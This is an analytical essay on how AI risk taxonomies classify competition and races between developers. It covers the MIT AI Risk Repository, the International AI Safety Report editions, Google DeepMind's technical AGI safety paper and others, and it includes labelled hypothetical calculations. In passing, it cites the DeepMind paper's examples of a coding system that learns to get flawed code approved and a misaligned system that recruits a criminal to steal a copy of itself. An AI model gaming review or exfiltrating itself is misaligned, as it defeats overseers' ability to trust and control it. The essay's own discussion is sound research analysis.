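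| Release | Documents added | Risks added | Documents with a risk in 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 5 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 1 |

The risks in the table add up to more than the 1,725 that Slattery and colleagues reported in March 2026 for the same 74 documents, so the rounded figures are only a rough guide.

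In 2024, the team reported that competitive dynamics appeared in 5 of 41 documents, or 12 percent. It had started with 43 documents, but two contained no risks that it could code. Pollution of the information ecosystem also appeared in 12 percent, and only the welfare and rights of AI systems appeared in fewer documents. Peter Slattery, who led the project, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy in *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024) that he was surprised to see these three topics so rarely. He had evidently expected other authors to pay more attention to competition, so its modest position in the scheme is weak evidence that he considered it a minor risk.

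By 2026 the share of documents that cover competition had risen to 21 percent, according to the summary table in the supplement. In the more detailed table, it is 14 of the 72 documents with usable risks, or 19 percent. The figures differ by about one document, and on either one competition is still the fifth least common of the 24 subdomains.

The rise came mostly from the releases of December 2024 and April 2025, in which 8 of the 22 new documents covered the race. In the December 2025 release only one of nine did, a paper on catastrophic risks that includes geopolitical risk. These numbers are not good evidence of a trend in expert opinion. Some of the added documents are older than the repository, including one from 2022 and one from 2023, so the rise partly reflects which documents the team chose to add. The additions are also not fully independent of the repository. One of them, *A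 Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, treats competition as a source of other risks, and its lead author, Risto Uuk, also worked on the repository.

Several of the 14 documents that include competitive dynamics are short lists of very large dangers. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 taxonomy of societal-scale risks and a 2023 review of risks from artificial general intelligence each cover only four subdomains, and competitive dynamics is one of them. Others, including the three documents with the widest coverage, are long lists of almost every risk. None of the three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues includes competitive dynamics. A race is more relevant to a list of serious dangers to the world than to a list of what could go wrong with a language model.

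The race's share of all risks in the database has stayed at about 1 percent. The percentages in two supplementary tables fit totals of 20 and 21 risks in subdomain 6.4. This share is a poor measure of attention because it depends on how finely each author divides a subject. An author who covers the race under a single heading adds only one risk to the total, even if that author considers it the most important risk. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, make up 3 percent of the database, or about 50 risks, but come from only five documents. The race has fewer than half as many entries, drawn from nearly three times as many documents.

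Multi-agent risks became the 24th subdomain some time between the first release and December 2025. Slattery and colleagues base most of its description on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 paper by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. One kind of multi-agent failure is conflict, in which AI agents with different goals compete harmfully. The contributing factors include selection pressures that reward bad behaviour and an inability to make commitments that others can trust. Both also appear in accounts of races between companies and states, but the repository puts multi-agent risks in domain 7, on AI safety and failures, and classes competition between developers as a socioeconomic problem.

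### Links between risks

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only documents in English, that one person did the initial coding of each risk, and that the database doesn't include how likely or severe each risk is. An expert who reviewed the Causal Taxonomy suggested adding likelihood and severity because they matter a great deal for policy, but the team left this for future work. For most entries, users can work around these gaps with other sources.

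The repository also does not capture how risks interact, which is a more serious limit on how it covers the race. In Hendrycks and colleagues' example of the stolen model, the company's hurry falls under one subdomain (6.4), its weak security under another (2.2) and the attack that follows under a third (4.2). The database does not connect them, so a user who reads the entry on attacks will not learn that competition made one more likely.

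Missing links between risks matter more for a race, where most of the danger comes through other risks, than for toxic content, which can hurt a reader directly. The MIT group has since reused the 24 subdomains for expert ratings, an incident tracker and a map of governance documents. Anyone who rates or counts competitive dynamics in these projects has to decide how much of the resulting harm to include.

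## Where does the International AI Safety Report put competition?

No edition of the International AI Safety Report lists the AI race as a separate risk. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), treats competition between developers as a risk factor. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), presents it as an obstacle to managing risks. The second full edition, published in February 2026, also leaves the race out of its list of risks.

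All three editions of the report sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last meaning broad harms from the widespread use of AI. The list of systemic risks has changed a good deal between editions, but it has never included competition.

| Edition | Entries under systemic risks | Place of competition |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Labour market, global AI divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Societal risk factor, at the end of the chapter on risks |
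| January 2025 | The same six, with the divide narrowed to AI research and development | Societal challenge, in the chapter on risk management |
| February 2026 | Labour market, human autonomy | No entry among the risks; company incentives are an obstacle to risk management |

### What governments asked for

The report began at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. The interim edition had 75 contributors, the 2025 edition had 96, and the 2026 edition had more than 100 authors, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

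Thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel for the interim edition, and the OECD joined them for the next one. The panel has included members from both China and the United States. It advises the writers, who decide what goes into the report. According to the *Second Key Update* (2025), a shorter report published between the full editions, the panel gives only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy.

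Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach a consensus within the panel before publishing the interim edition, and they printed the two objections that remained. Both came from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, who found the tone too negative and wanted more on AI's effects on society, on regulation and on human rights. No adviser recorded an objection to the edition's treatment of competition.

The International AI Safety Report summarizes research and recommends no policies. This limits its coverage of competition more than that of most other subjects, because the obvious remedies for a race are rules that bind every competitor. The interim edition leaves political, legal and social measures out of its chapter on reducing risk, although it describes them as equally important. Both the 2024 and 2025 editions also deliberately leave out how regulation might affect the speed of AI development.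 They therefore explain why competition might weaken safety, but not what a government could do about it. The OECD's list, by contrast, includes a policy action to address the race.

The interim edition also excludes military uses of AI, such as lethal autonomous weapons, because other international forums cover them. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the military race a large part of their 2023 category, and this exclusion put much of that material out of scope regardless of where the interim edition placed competition.

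### A societal risk factor in 2024

The interim edition's chapter on risks has four parts. Three cover groups of risks, and the fourth covers "cross-cutting risk factors", which are conditions that can contribute to harm. The report states that these factors "are distinct from risks".

Seven of the factors are technical. For instance, developers understand little about how their models work internally, and a faulty model can quickly reach a very large number of users. The other four are societal. Competing developers may have little incentive to reduce risks, regulation may lag behind the technology, opaque systems make it hard to establish who is liable for harm, and tracking how people train and use models is difficult. The International AI Safety Report lists competition first among the four but doesn't describe the order as a ranking.

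The International AI Safety Report argues that a leading model is very expensive to develop but fairly cheap to supply to each additional user, so a developer that gets ahead may quickly capture a large share of the market. This gives developers a strong incentive to put building the most capable model above all else. They may race while underinvesting in safety and ethics, and a developer that commits to strict standards when others do not may fall behind.

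The International AI Safety Report then applies similar reasoning to governments. Countries might compete for AI companies by offering lax regulation, which might be too weak to keep people safe at home or abroad. The countries in this race are competing to host developers, which they could do without building any AI of their own, so it differs from what most people mean by a race between states.

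The report also describes related pressures in two other passages, without calling them a race. In the section on loss of control, it suggests that economic pressure may favour automation despite its possible harms, and that handing critical responsibilities to AI systems could make a loss of control more likely. In a later chapter, it notes that human checks can slow a system down, which could conflict with the economic incentives of the companies that use it. Both pressures can exist without a close rival, though a rival would strengthen them.

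The International AI Safety Report's evidence for the race itself is thin. The report cites four works, three of which are about modelling AI races, including a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The fourth is about international labour law, which the report uses as an analogy for countries that compete through lax rules. A theoretical model can show what developers would do if, say, skipping precautions made them a certain amount faster, but not how much real developers skip.

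The International AI Safety Report is mostly suitably cautious in its wording about competition. It says developers "may have limited incentives" to reduce risks, and it describes a race to the bottom as a concern that people have raised. It gives no source for its firmest claim, that competition between developers has been intense in recent years.

### A challenge for risk management in 2025

The 2025 edition has no part on cross-cutting risk factors. It moves competition to the next chapter, "Technical approaches to risk management", as the second of four societal challenges, after the slow pace of regulation. It presents competition as a reason why developers may do less to mitigate risks, whereas the 2024 edition presented it as a condition that made several risks more likely or more severe. The practical difference is small, since a company that shortens its tests to beat a rival has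 managed its risks less well and may release a more dangerous product.

The International AI Safety Report explains the market more fully than before. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent $40 million training GPT-4, while answering a single query probably costs a few cents. Suppose that two developers each spend $40 million on a model and then earn two cents per query in a market of three billion queries. Apart from the training cost, these figures are invented. If the developers split the market equally, each earns $30 million and loses $10 million overall. If one takes the whole market, it makes a profit of $20 million and the other loses its entire $40 million. This $60 million gap gives a developer a strong reason to skip a month of safety tests if it expects to lose the lead by running them.

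These costs explain why second place is so bad, but they don't show that skipping tests helps a developer come first. The International AI Safety Report concludes only that developers have a strong incentive to cut corners if doing so could give them the most capable model.

Most of the new evidence comes from other industries. According to the International AI Safety Report, economic theory and empirical studies show that competing firms tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong. (A network effect makes a product more valuable as more people use it.) The report's example is early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety procedures to keep ticket prices competitive. The report also compares AI with social media, where people joined the platforms their friends already used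 and newer networks struggled to grow.

Neither comparison fits AI developers very well. The airlines saved money by being less careful, whereas a developer in a race is mainly trying to save time. An airline with thin margins also differs from a company that might capture most of a new market. Unlike with social media, few people need their friends to use the same chatbot. The network effect described in the interim edition is less direct, because it depends on developers using data from their users to improve their models.

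The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market "are currently lacking", and concludes only that the theory and the evidence from other fields "suggest cause for concern". It also gives the counterargument that a company that releases a risky model could lose its users' trust and damage its reputation, so its long-term interests may favour more investment in safety than short-term competition suggests. It doesn't estimate which effect is stronger.

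The report's main claim about competition is firmer than it was in 2024. The 2024 version said developers "may have limited incentives" to reduce risks. The newer version says they "face strong competitive pressure" and treats only the effect of that pressure as uncertain. The new evidence only partly supports this change, because it concerns how competition affects safety in other markets and doesn't measure how much pressure AI developers are under.

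The passage's wording shows no sign that companies softened it, though they had more influence on this edition. Bengio excluded private-sector input in 2024 to avoid conflicts of interest, but the 2025 reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all of which compete to build AI models.

The section on societal challenges now includes states in its definition of a race to the bottom, as actors that, like companies, may put rapid AI development before safety. It no longer mentions countries that compete through lax regulation. This definition is closer to the usual idea of a race between states, but the section's evidence is about companies.

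The International AI Safety Report gives competition as only one of several reasons for underinvestment in safety. Companies don't pay for all the harm their systems do to other people, much as polluters don't. They may also spend too little on preventing harm that appears long after the decision that caused it. A company that hospitals or banks depend on may take more risks because it expects the government to rescue it, although the report describes the evidence for this effect as mixed. The report's next section adds that developers typically have no strong incentive to give outside evaluators the access they need. None of these problems requires a close rival, so if they are large, developers would still spend too little on safety after a race had ended.

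### Why did competition move?

In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio says the experts restructured the report to make it more relevant to policymakers, partly by highlighting evidence gaps and key challenges. He doesn't mention the risk factors or competition, so any more specific explanation of the restructuring is an inference.

The interim edition lists technical and societal risk factors, and the 2025 edition lists technical and societal challenges. The 2025 edition probably converted the whole list. Some passages changed little, including the one on races to the bottom and another on how quickly a faulty model can spread, which in both editions cites the 100 million users ChatGPT gained within two months. If the whole list was converted, competition moved with the rest of it, and the change is weak evidence of how serious competition was considered to be.

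The new position still affects who is likely to read about competition. In 2024, the topic came at the end of the chapter on risks, so anyone who read the whole chapter would have reached it. In 2025, the same reader would have had to continue into a chapter whose title refers to technical approaches. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the 2025 edition, the part on mitigation is mainly about technical methods. Competition fits awkwardly there because technical methods don't remove rivals.

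The placement can also affect lists that others compile from the report. The MIT repository has nothing from either edition under competitive dynamics, probably because the interim edition explicitly presents competition as something other than a risk and the 2025 edition presents it as a challenge.

### Why is market concentration a risk when the race is not?

Both the 2024 and 2025 editions list market concentration as a systemic risk, and their argument also starts from high fixed costs. Few companies can afford to build a leading model, so a handful dominate the market. If many banks or hospitals then rely on the same few systems, a single fault could disrupt all of them at once. High fixed costs therefore lead to both market concentration, which the editions classify as a systemic risk, and competition for the market, which they classify as a risk factor or a challenge.

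Market concentration also looks like a risk factor under the interim edition's definition. A bug, a bias or a cyberattack causes the harm directly, and concentration makes the damage more widespread. The 2025 summary warns that concentration could make societies "more vulnerable to several systemic risks", which is close to the interim edition's definition of a risk factor a year earlier.

The 2025 edition lists market concentration as a systemic risk and discusses it again among the societal challenges, in the passage on companies that expect to be rescued if they fail. The report could have treated the AI race the same way, with one entry for the harm it does and another for its effect on risk management, but it doesn't, and it gives no reason.

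Weak evidence is unlikely to be the reason the International AI Safety Report has no entry for competition in its list of risks. Both editions list loss of control, while calling it hypothetical and reporting that experts disagree widely about its likelihood. The definition of systemic risk doesn't fully explain the omission either. The report links systemic risks to the widespread deployment of AI, and a race begins while developers are still building their models. But disputes over copyrighted training data also begin at that stage, and the report includes an entry for copyright.

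There is little evidence that diplomacy shaped how the International AI Safety Report treats competition, although its panel includes advisers from rival governments. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the published objections to the interim edition show no sign of a dispute about racing.

More likely, the International AI Safety Report has no entry for a race because each entry was meant to describe a recognizable harm or failure. Market concentration fits because it can make many services fail at once, and the entry's full title is "Market concentration and single points of failure". A race has no comparable failure of its own. If a developer rushes out an unreliable model, the harm already belongs under malfunctions, and if criminals use the model, it belongs under malicious use. Leaving out the race avoids counting the same harm twice, as the 2023 overview by Hendrycks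 and colleagues did.

Of the systemic risks, the entry on the global AI divide comes closest to covering rivalry between states. It describes how AI research and computing power are concentrated in a few Western countries and China, and how this disadvantages countries without them. The entry addresses the gap between the leading countries and the rest, not the pressure that the leaders put on one another in a race, which may be strongest when they are close together.

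### The 2025 updates and the 2026 edition

Bengio and his colleagues published two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), published in October, covers new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems. The *Second Key Update*, published in November, covers technical safeguards and risk management. Both updates supplement the report on particular subjects and do not reclassify the risks.

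The 2026 edition changed the systemic group much more. Bengio and colleagues kept only the labour market from the six earlier entries and added one on human autonomy. They dropped privacy, copyright and the environment when they narrowed the report's scope. They also dropped market concentration and the research divide, probably for the same reason. The list of risks therefore no longer has an entry for market concentration, the most likely outcome of a race between developers, and it still has none for the race itself.

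The entry on autonomy concerns people's ability to make informed decisions. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the new edition, early findings suggest that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages people to trust results without enough scrutiny. Hendrycks and colleagues had put job losses and a more extreme form of dependence, enfeeblement, under the AI race. The 2026 edition lists both subjects separately as systemic risks. This suits harms that could happen without a race, but readers can no longer tell from the heading that competition might speed them up.

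Company incentives are still among the obstacles to managing risk. heise online lists three: new capabilities are unpredictable, researchers don't know enough about how models work, and AI companies' economic incentives hinder transparency. The third resembles the role competition had in 2025 but is narrower, because a company can be secretive without being careless. It may also be secretive for reasons unrelated to its rivals. For example, the interim edition mentions that developers may hide their training data for fear of copyright claims.

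Bengio and colleagues also changed the definition of a race to the bottom. In 2025 it meant putting rapid AI development before safety, but the 2026 definition is about cutting safeguards to gain an advantage, which need not involve speed. The new definition would cover a developer that dismisses half its safety staff to save money, even if it released its next model no sooner. It also fits the 2025 edition's airline example better than the old definition did.

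The 2026 glossary still has an entry for "risk factor", although the report has not included a list of risk factors since the interim edition, where it took up about five pages. A new version of the list would give competition a clear place in the report without making it a fourth group of risks.

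## How does Google DeepMind's scheme handle competition?

Competition seems to belong under structural risks in Google DeepMind's list of AI risks, but the company's researchers put that whole area out of scope, and their fuller account of it doesn't mention a race between developers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe four areas of risk and propose technical defences against two of them, misuse and misalignment. They consider only severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They focus on AI systems that would match the top one percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030.

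### Four areas, grouped by remedy

Shah and colleagues group risks that similar measures would reduce, so they classify a harm more by who intended it than by whether it was a cyberattack or a pandemic. For example, a developer can vet customers to keep hostile users away from a dangerous model, but this doesn't help if the model itself is hostile.

| Area | What happens | Main driver | In scope? |
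|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realizing it | The real world is complex | No |
| Structural risks | Several people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully | Incentives, culture and similar conditions | No |

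Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether an AI system "knows" why its output is harmful. They use the word very broadly, to cover any case where the reason lies in the system or its training. A program that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned in this sense, even if it has no hidden plan. A chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody told it where the user was.

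Under this broad definition, many harms from a race would probably count as misalignment. In one of the paper's examples, a coding system learns to get its code approved instead of writing good code, because human reviewers overlook subtle faults. A developer in a hurry would presumably give its reviewers less time, so they would miss more of these faults. The resulting harm would still count as misalignment, whatever the reason for the hurry.

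Shah and colleagues say the four areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and don't cover every risk. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, which would involve both misalignment and misuse. They recommend using defences from both areas in such cases. This is more flexible than the MIT repository's rule of one category per risk, and a harm from a rushed release could in principle fall under both misalignment and structural risks.

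### What counts as a structural risk?

Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems. A harm counts as structural only if nobody could have prevented it "simply by changing one person's behaviour" or by fixing the alignment or safety controls of a single AI system. In a diagram, they list the main driver as "Incentives, culture, etc." and add that no single agent is at fault. A race between developers fits this driver well, since developers hurry mostly because of what they stand to gain or lose.

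The chapter on risk areas defines structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI system intends and whose causes work slowly enough that people, in principle, have plenty of time to respond. The lack of intent separates structural risks from misuse and misalignment, while the slower causes separate them from mistakes, which come from a short series of outputs.

These definitions can classify the same harm differently. If fifty factories poison a river, each owner is at fault, but the fish would still die if one owner stopped. The wording about fault also matches how Shah had understood "structural" two years earlier, in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. David Krueger, who wrote the post, granted that Shah had a point about blame. But he worried that without the word "structural", people would think developers only need to be more careful, and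 would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

### Why structural risks are out of scope

Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks partly because there are many of them and each often needs its own approach. These risks are also much harder for an AI developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions. The chapter adds that people may need a broader political discussion to decide what would count as a solution.

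These are good reasons for a technical paper to leave out a race. A developer can delay its own model but can't make a rival do the same. Shah and colleagues explicitly call structural risks serious, so the omission is weak evidence that they consider those risks unimportant. They also leave out mistakes, but because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely.

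Before introducing the four areas, Shah and colleagues write that technical solutions need effective governance alongside them. They consider wider agreement on standards especially important, so that competitive pressure doesn't cause a race to the bottom on safety, and they hope their paper will help build that agreement. They evidently think a developer can do something about a race, if only by publishing its methods and arguing that others should use them, though this is a modest contribution because a published standard doesn't oblige anyone to follow it.

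Shah and colleagues also expect some of their technical work to help with structural risks. For example, if developers learn to train models towards almost any target, governments could require models to follow loosely worded rules. Such rules would ease a race only if they applied to every competitor.

Competition affects whether developers use the defences in the rest of the paper, so leaving it out matters in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that security measures can slow down development and deployment. They would introduce the burdensome ones only when tests show that a model may be dangerous, as in the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A developer that slows down alone may still fall behind. The paper advises combining defences from several areas, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it includes none from the structural area beyond what its technical methods contribute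 indirectly.

### The missing example

The chapter gives examples of structural risks at three scales. Individuals could be distracted from real relationships by AI companions, lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work, or find it hard to know what to trust. Societies could gradually lose control as AI systems take on political and economic responsibilities, and AI surveillance could make dictatorships very stable. People might also settle moral questions by asking the same AI assistant, which could fix today's values in place. Globally, AI could make deniable attacks easier and so upset the balance between attack and defence.

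None of these examples is a race between developers or states. The closest is the gradual loss of control, since organizations might hand decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors. Shah and colleagues don't make that connection, but they present the list only as a set of examples, so they may well accept a race as another example.

Competition appears in the scheme's category of mistakes. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from a mistake most plausible in two settings, the development of harmful technologies and military use. Competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. Competition is therefore a risk factor for mistakes, much as it was for several risks in the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report.

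One remedy in Google DeepMind's paper is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes. The paper cites the leaders of the United States and China, who affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remedy depends on restraint by two rivals, a kind of solution the paper leaves out for structural risks.

Shah and colleagues' optimism about mistakes also depends on developers continuing to follow normal safety practices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is less optimistic, arguing that AI development often follows the "move fast and break things" mentality of consumer software, where failures are inconveniences, rather than the norms of high-stakes industries. If competition encourages that mentality, the safety practices that Shah and colleagues rely on may be weakest when developers are racing.

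### How a perspective became a category

The idea of structural risk goes back to a 2019 essay by Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the DeepMind paper. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object to looking only at the last step before a harm, where one finds a person who misused a technology or a system that failed. Their example is the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railway schedules were so interlocked that states had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a huge war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but a technology can do harm through the choices it forces on people.

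Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked both how AI changes the conditions in which people act and how existing conditions affect what people do with AI. All the examples in the DeepMind chapter, including the railway, are about the effects of a technology on society, so they illustrate only the first question. Competition between developers belongs mainly to the second, because a race to release models is an effect of existing incentives on AI, as is Uber's decision to switch off the emergency brake. Dafoe knew about both questions, so the most likely explanation is that DeepMind spent little space on an area it wasn't going to address.

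The essay presented structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents. Within five months, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) used "structural risks" for a group of risks that "don't quite fit under narrow definitions of accident and misuse". It describes them as AI systems shaping the broader environment in subtle but harmful ways, which again covers only the effects of AI. An author can fairly easily put a group of risks out of scope, but it would be odd to exclude a perspective that also applies to misuse and accidents, since incentives affect both.

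Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that many risks need collective norms or institutions. Rivals would have to agree on what the problem is, set limits, and find ways to monitor compliance and credibly punish violations. The essay cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that states sometimes manage this. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out because no single company or country can solve them, which is nearly the same reason Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to study them.

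### Two developers and a shortened test

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model. Each release has a 5 percent chance of causing severe harm after short testing, or a 1 percent chance after full testing. The figures are invented, and the two chances are independent.

| Testing | Calculation | Chance of at least one severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers test briefly | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 | 9.75% |
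| One tests briefly and one tests fully | 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 | 5.95% |
| Both developers test fully | 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 | 1.99% |

If one of the two developers tests fully, the risk falls by 3.8 percentage points, about half the reduction they would achieve if both did. But in the situations that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, the risk stays about the same when one party changes its behaviour. A race with more developers is closer to those situations. If ten developers all test briefly, the chance of at least one severe harm is 40.1 percent, and if one of them tests fully, it is still 37.6 percent.

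The DeepMind definition is harder to satisfy because it depends on what would have prevented a particular harm. Suppose that one of the two developers tests briefly and its model then causes severe harm. Since full testing removes four-fifths of the risk, there is an 80 percent chance that it would have prevented this harm (assuming that it creates no new risks). If it would have, better safety controls on one system would have been enough, so the harm isn't structural if the definition is read literally. In the other 20 percent of cases, the harm would have happened even after full testing, so the shortened test didn't cause it. The definition therefore excludes the extra harms from the race, because a single developer could have prevented each of them.

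It also excludes the Uber crash, because one engineer could have prevented the death by leaving the emergency brake on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could still use the crash as an example because they were asking about the level of risk. If the engineer had left the brake on, the pressure to impress the new chief executive would have remained and could have led to another shortcut.

The other definitions don't clearly include the two-developer case either. A developer that shortens its tests is at least partly at fault. If a terrorist uses the under-tested model, a human intended the harm, and if the model is misaligned, the AI system may have caused it knowingly. The condition about slow causes is easier to meet, because a race can build up over years. But Shah and colleagues also think AI research could accelerate so much that people have very little time to react, and a race under those conditions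 might not be slow enough to qualify.

### The rival's part in the decision

The best reply is that a rival shaped the developer's choice, so the developer couldn't "simply" have changed its behaviour. Suppose the two developers compete for a market worth $100 million. If they test equally, they release at the same time and earn $50 million each. If only one tests fully, it releases late and earns $20 million, while its rival earns $80 million. Severe harm costs the developer responsible $200 million, so the expected cost is $10 million after short testing and $2 million after full testing. The table below shows a developer's expected profit.

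| | Rival tests briefly | Rival tests fully |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests briefly | $40 million | $70 million |
| Developer tests fully | $18 million | $48 million |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma, because each makes $22 million more by testing briefly, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both tested fully. A developer that tests fully while its rival doesn't gives up more than half of its expected profit. A developer that causes harm after testing briefly could have prevented it, but few companies would give up that much profit unless their competitors had to do the same.

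One developer's care also reduces risk less if its customers switch to the rival. Suppose a model's chance of causing severe harm is proportional to its market share. The careful developer's share falls from 50 to 20 percent, so its chance of causing severe harm falls from 1 to 0.4 percent, while the rival's share rises to 80 percent and its chance rises from 5 to 8 percent. The chance of at least one severe harm is then 8.4 percent, only slightly below the 9.75 percent when both test briefly. (Profits change a little under this assumption, but short testing is still more profitable.) This effect is much closer to the original idea of structural risk.

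*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that rivals influence one another's choices. It reports that both the opponent's behaviour and a player's position in the race influenced unsafe choices. But these findings came from exploratory analyses that weren't preregistered. The race was short and highly simplified, and the player bore the risk, not society. Every version included a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would choose the unsafe option without one.

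The reply is also weaker if rivals do respond to each other. A developer that tests fully might persuade its rival to do the same, which would lower the risk from 9.75 to 1.99 percent. One developer's change in behaviour would then greatly reduce the risk, and the case would fit the literal wording of the DeepMind definition even less well.

The reply also needs a limit. Incentives influence almost every decision a company makes, so if any such influence made a harm structural, nearly all accidents would be structural. A better rule might count a harm as structural only if the developer could not have been careful without losing business to a less careful competitor. This would include the two-developer case but exclude a company with no rivals that skipped a test because its tester was ill.

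### A broader definition

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including incentives, unequal power and chains of events in which each side responds to the other. This definition easily includes a race, and it doesn't depend on whether one developer could have prevented the harm.

Kilian divides structural risks into three categories by the direction of cause and effect. In the first, an existing social condition leads to an AI hazard. The paper's example is close to the two-developer case, with a competitor in an economic or geopolitical race releasing an unsafe, misaligned model before testing it thoroughly. In the second, an AI system changes society, as when social media algorithms contribute to political polarization. The third covers feedback loops, in which causes and effects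 reinforce each other.

A race is also the main example of a feedback loop. Companies cut corners on safety to stay ahead, while states invest in AI for national security, which adds to the commercial competition. According to Kilian, China's policy of combining civilian and military research increased distrust in the West. The United States then restricted China's access to advanced chips, which sped up the growth of China's own chip industry. The race thus belongs in two of the three categories, and Kilian concedes that deciding which comes first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

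Kilian also proposes an index of structural risk, similar to those companies use to assess a country's political risk. It would cover the spread of AI, its integration into business and defence, AI policy, and people's dependence on AI. None of its eight variables measures a race directly. The closest are the pace of AI development and a measure of companies and states that fail to adopt good practices. Experts would have to use judgement to turn material such as press reports into numbers.

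This definition is so broad that it excludes very little. Kilian thinks most AI risks have structural underpinnings, so the label doesn't help a developer decide which problems it can handle alone. Shah and colleagues grouped risks by remedy partly to make that decision easier. By their principle, the two-developer case needs defences from two areas, because each developer can test its own model but may need a rule that binds both before it can test fully without falling behind.

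## Which overviews treat competition as a source of other risks?

Some overviews list the ways AI could do harm separately from the conditions that make harm more likely, and put competition among the conditions. The interim International AI Safety Report similarly included competition in its cross-cutting risk factors, a category that later editions dropped. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by Risto Uuk and colleagues, is the fullest example, with 13 kinds of risk and a separate table of 50 sources of risk.

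### Four competitive sources among fifty

Uuk and colleagues wanted to record how academics describe large-scale risks from AI, partly to help with the guidance that the EU AI Act requires for developers of general-purpose models. They searched three databases for documents that mention AI together with terms such as "structural risk" or "societal harm", and found 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, and a closer check left 86 documents. The team quickly noted the risks and their sources in each, and left more thorough coding for a later version.

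The 13 risks are broad. One, "control", covers AI systems that act against human interests, and others cover warfare, democracy, the economy and harm to animals. A source is a "causal or contributing factor to the harm in focus". The 50 sources vary widely, and include biased training data, energy-intensive computing and terrorists' access to AI. Four of them mention competition or a race. Uuk and colleagues don't match sources to risks, so the last column below is only a plausible reading of their descriptions.

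| Source | How it could lead to harm | Closest risks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous development races | Developers under pressure neglect safety measures | Control |
| Geopolitical competition for superiority | Rivalry over AI raises tensions between countries | Security |
| Winner-take-all dynamics | A few organizations gain large economic and security advantages | Power |
| High-speed AI operations | Fast systems in competitive settings make errors that people can't catch in time | Economy, warfare |

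Unlike the other three sources, the last involves competition between users of AI, such as trading firms, rather than between the companies or states that develop it. A trading firm with a slower system loses money to a faster one even if no developer is rushing. Separating these sources is useful because they need different remedies. An automatic trading halt would limit the damage from fast errors, but it would not reduce tension between the United States and China.

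The two lists overlap, however. The risk called "security" includes arms races, so a race between states is a risk in one table and a source in the other. Similarly, winner-take-all dynamics are described by their result, a few organizations with large advantages, which is almost the same as the risk called "power". The table doesn't mention that the prospect of this result also makes developers hurry.

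Uuk and colleagues offer no evidence that any of these paths is real, and they don't claim to. Their paper is "purely descriptive", so a source is in the table because somebody in the 86 documents discussed it. The table doesn't give the number of documents behind each source either. It is good evidence that academics have proposed these four paths and almost no evidence about how often competition leads to harm. (The MIT repository, which later added the paper, has only one kind of entry, so it records sources like these as risks.)

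### A cause for engineers to check

Gipiškis and colleagues include "Competitive pressures in GPAI product release" in their checklist of risk sources for general-purpose AI (GPAI). They argue that a large model costs so much to develop that losing to a rival could ruin the company, so the company puts its survival first and spends more time on the model's capabilities and less on evaluating its safety. They add that this is especially dangerous if more capable models are also riskier. That seems right, since skipping a few tests on a simple tool like a spell-checker would do little harm.

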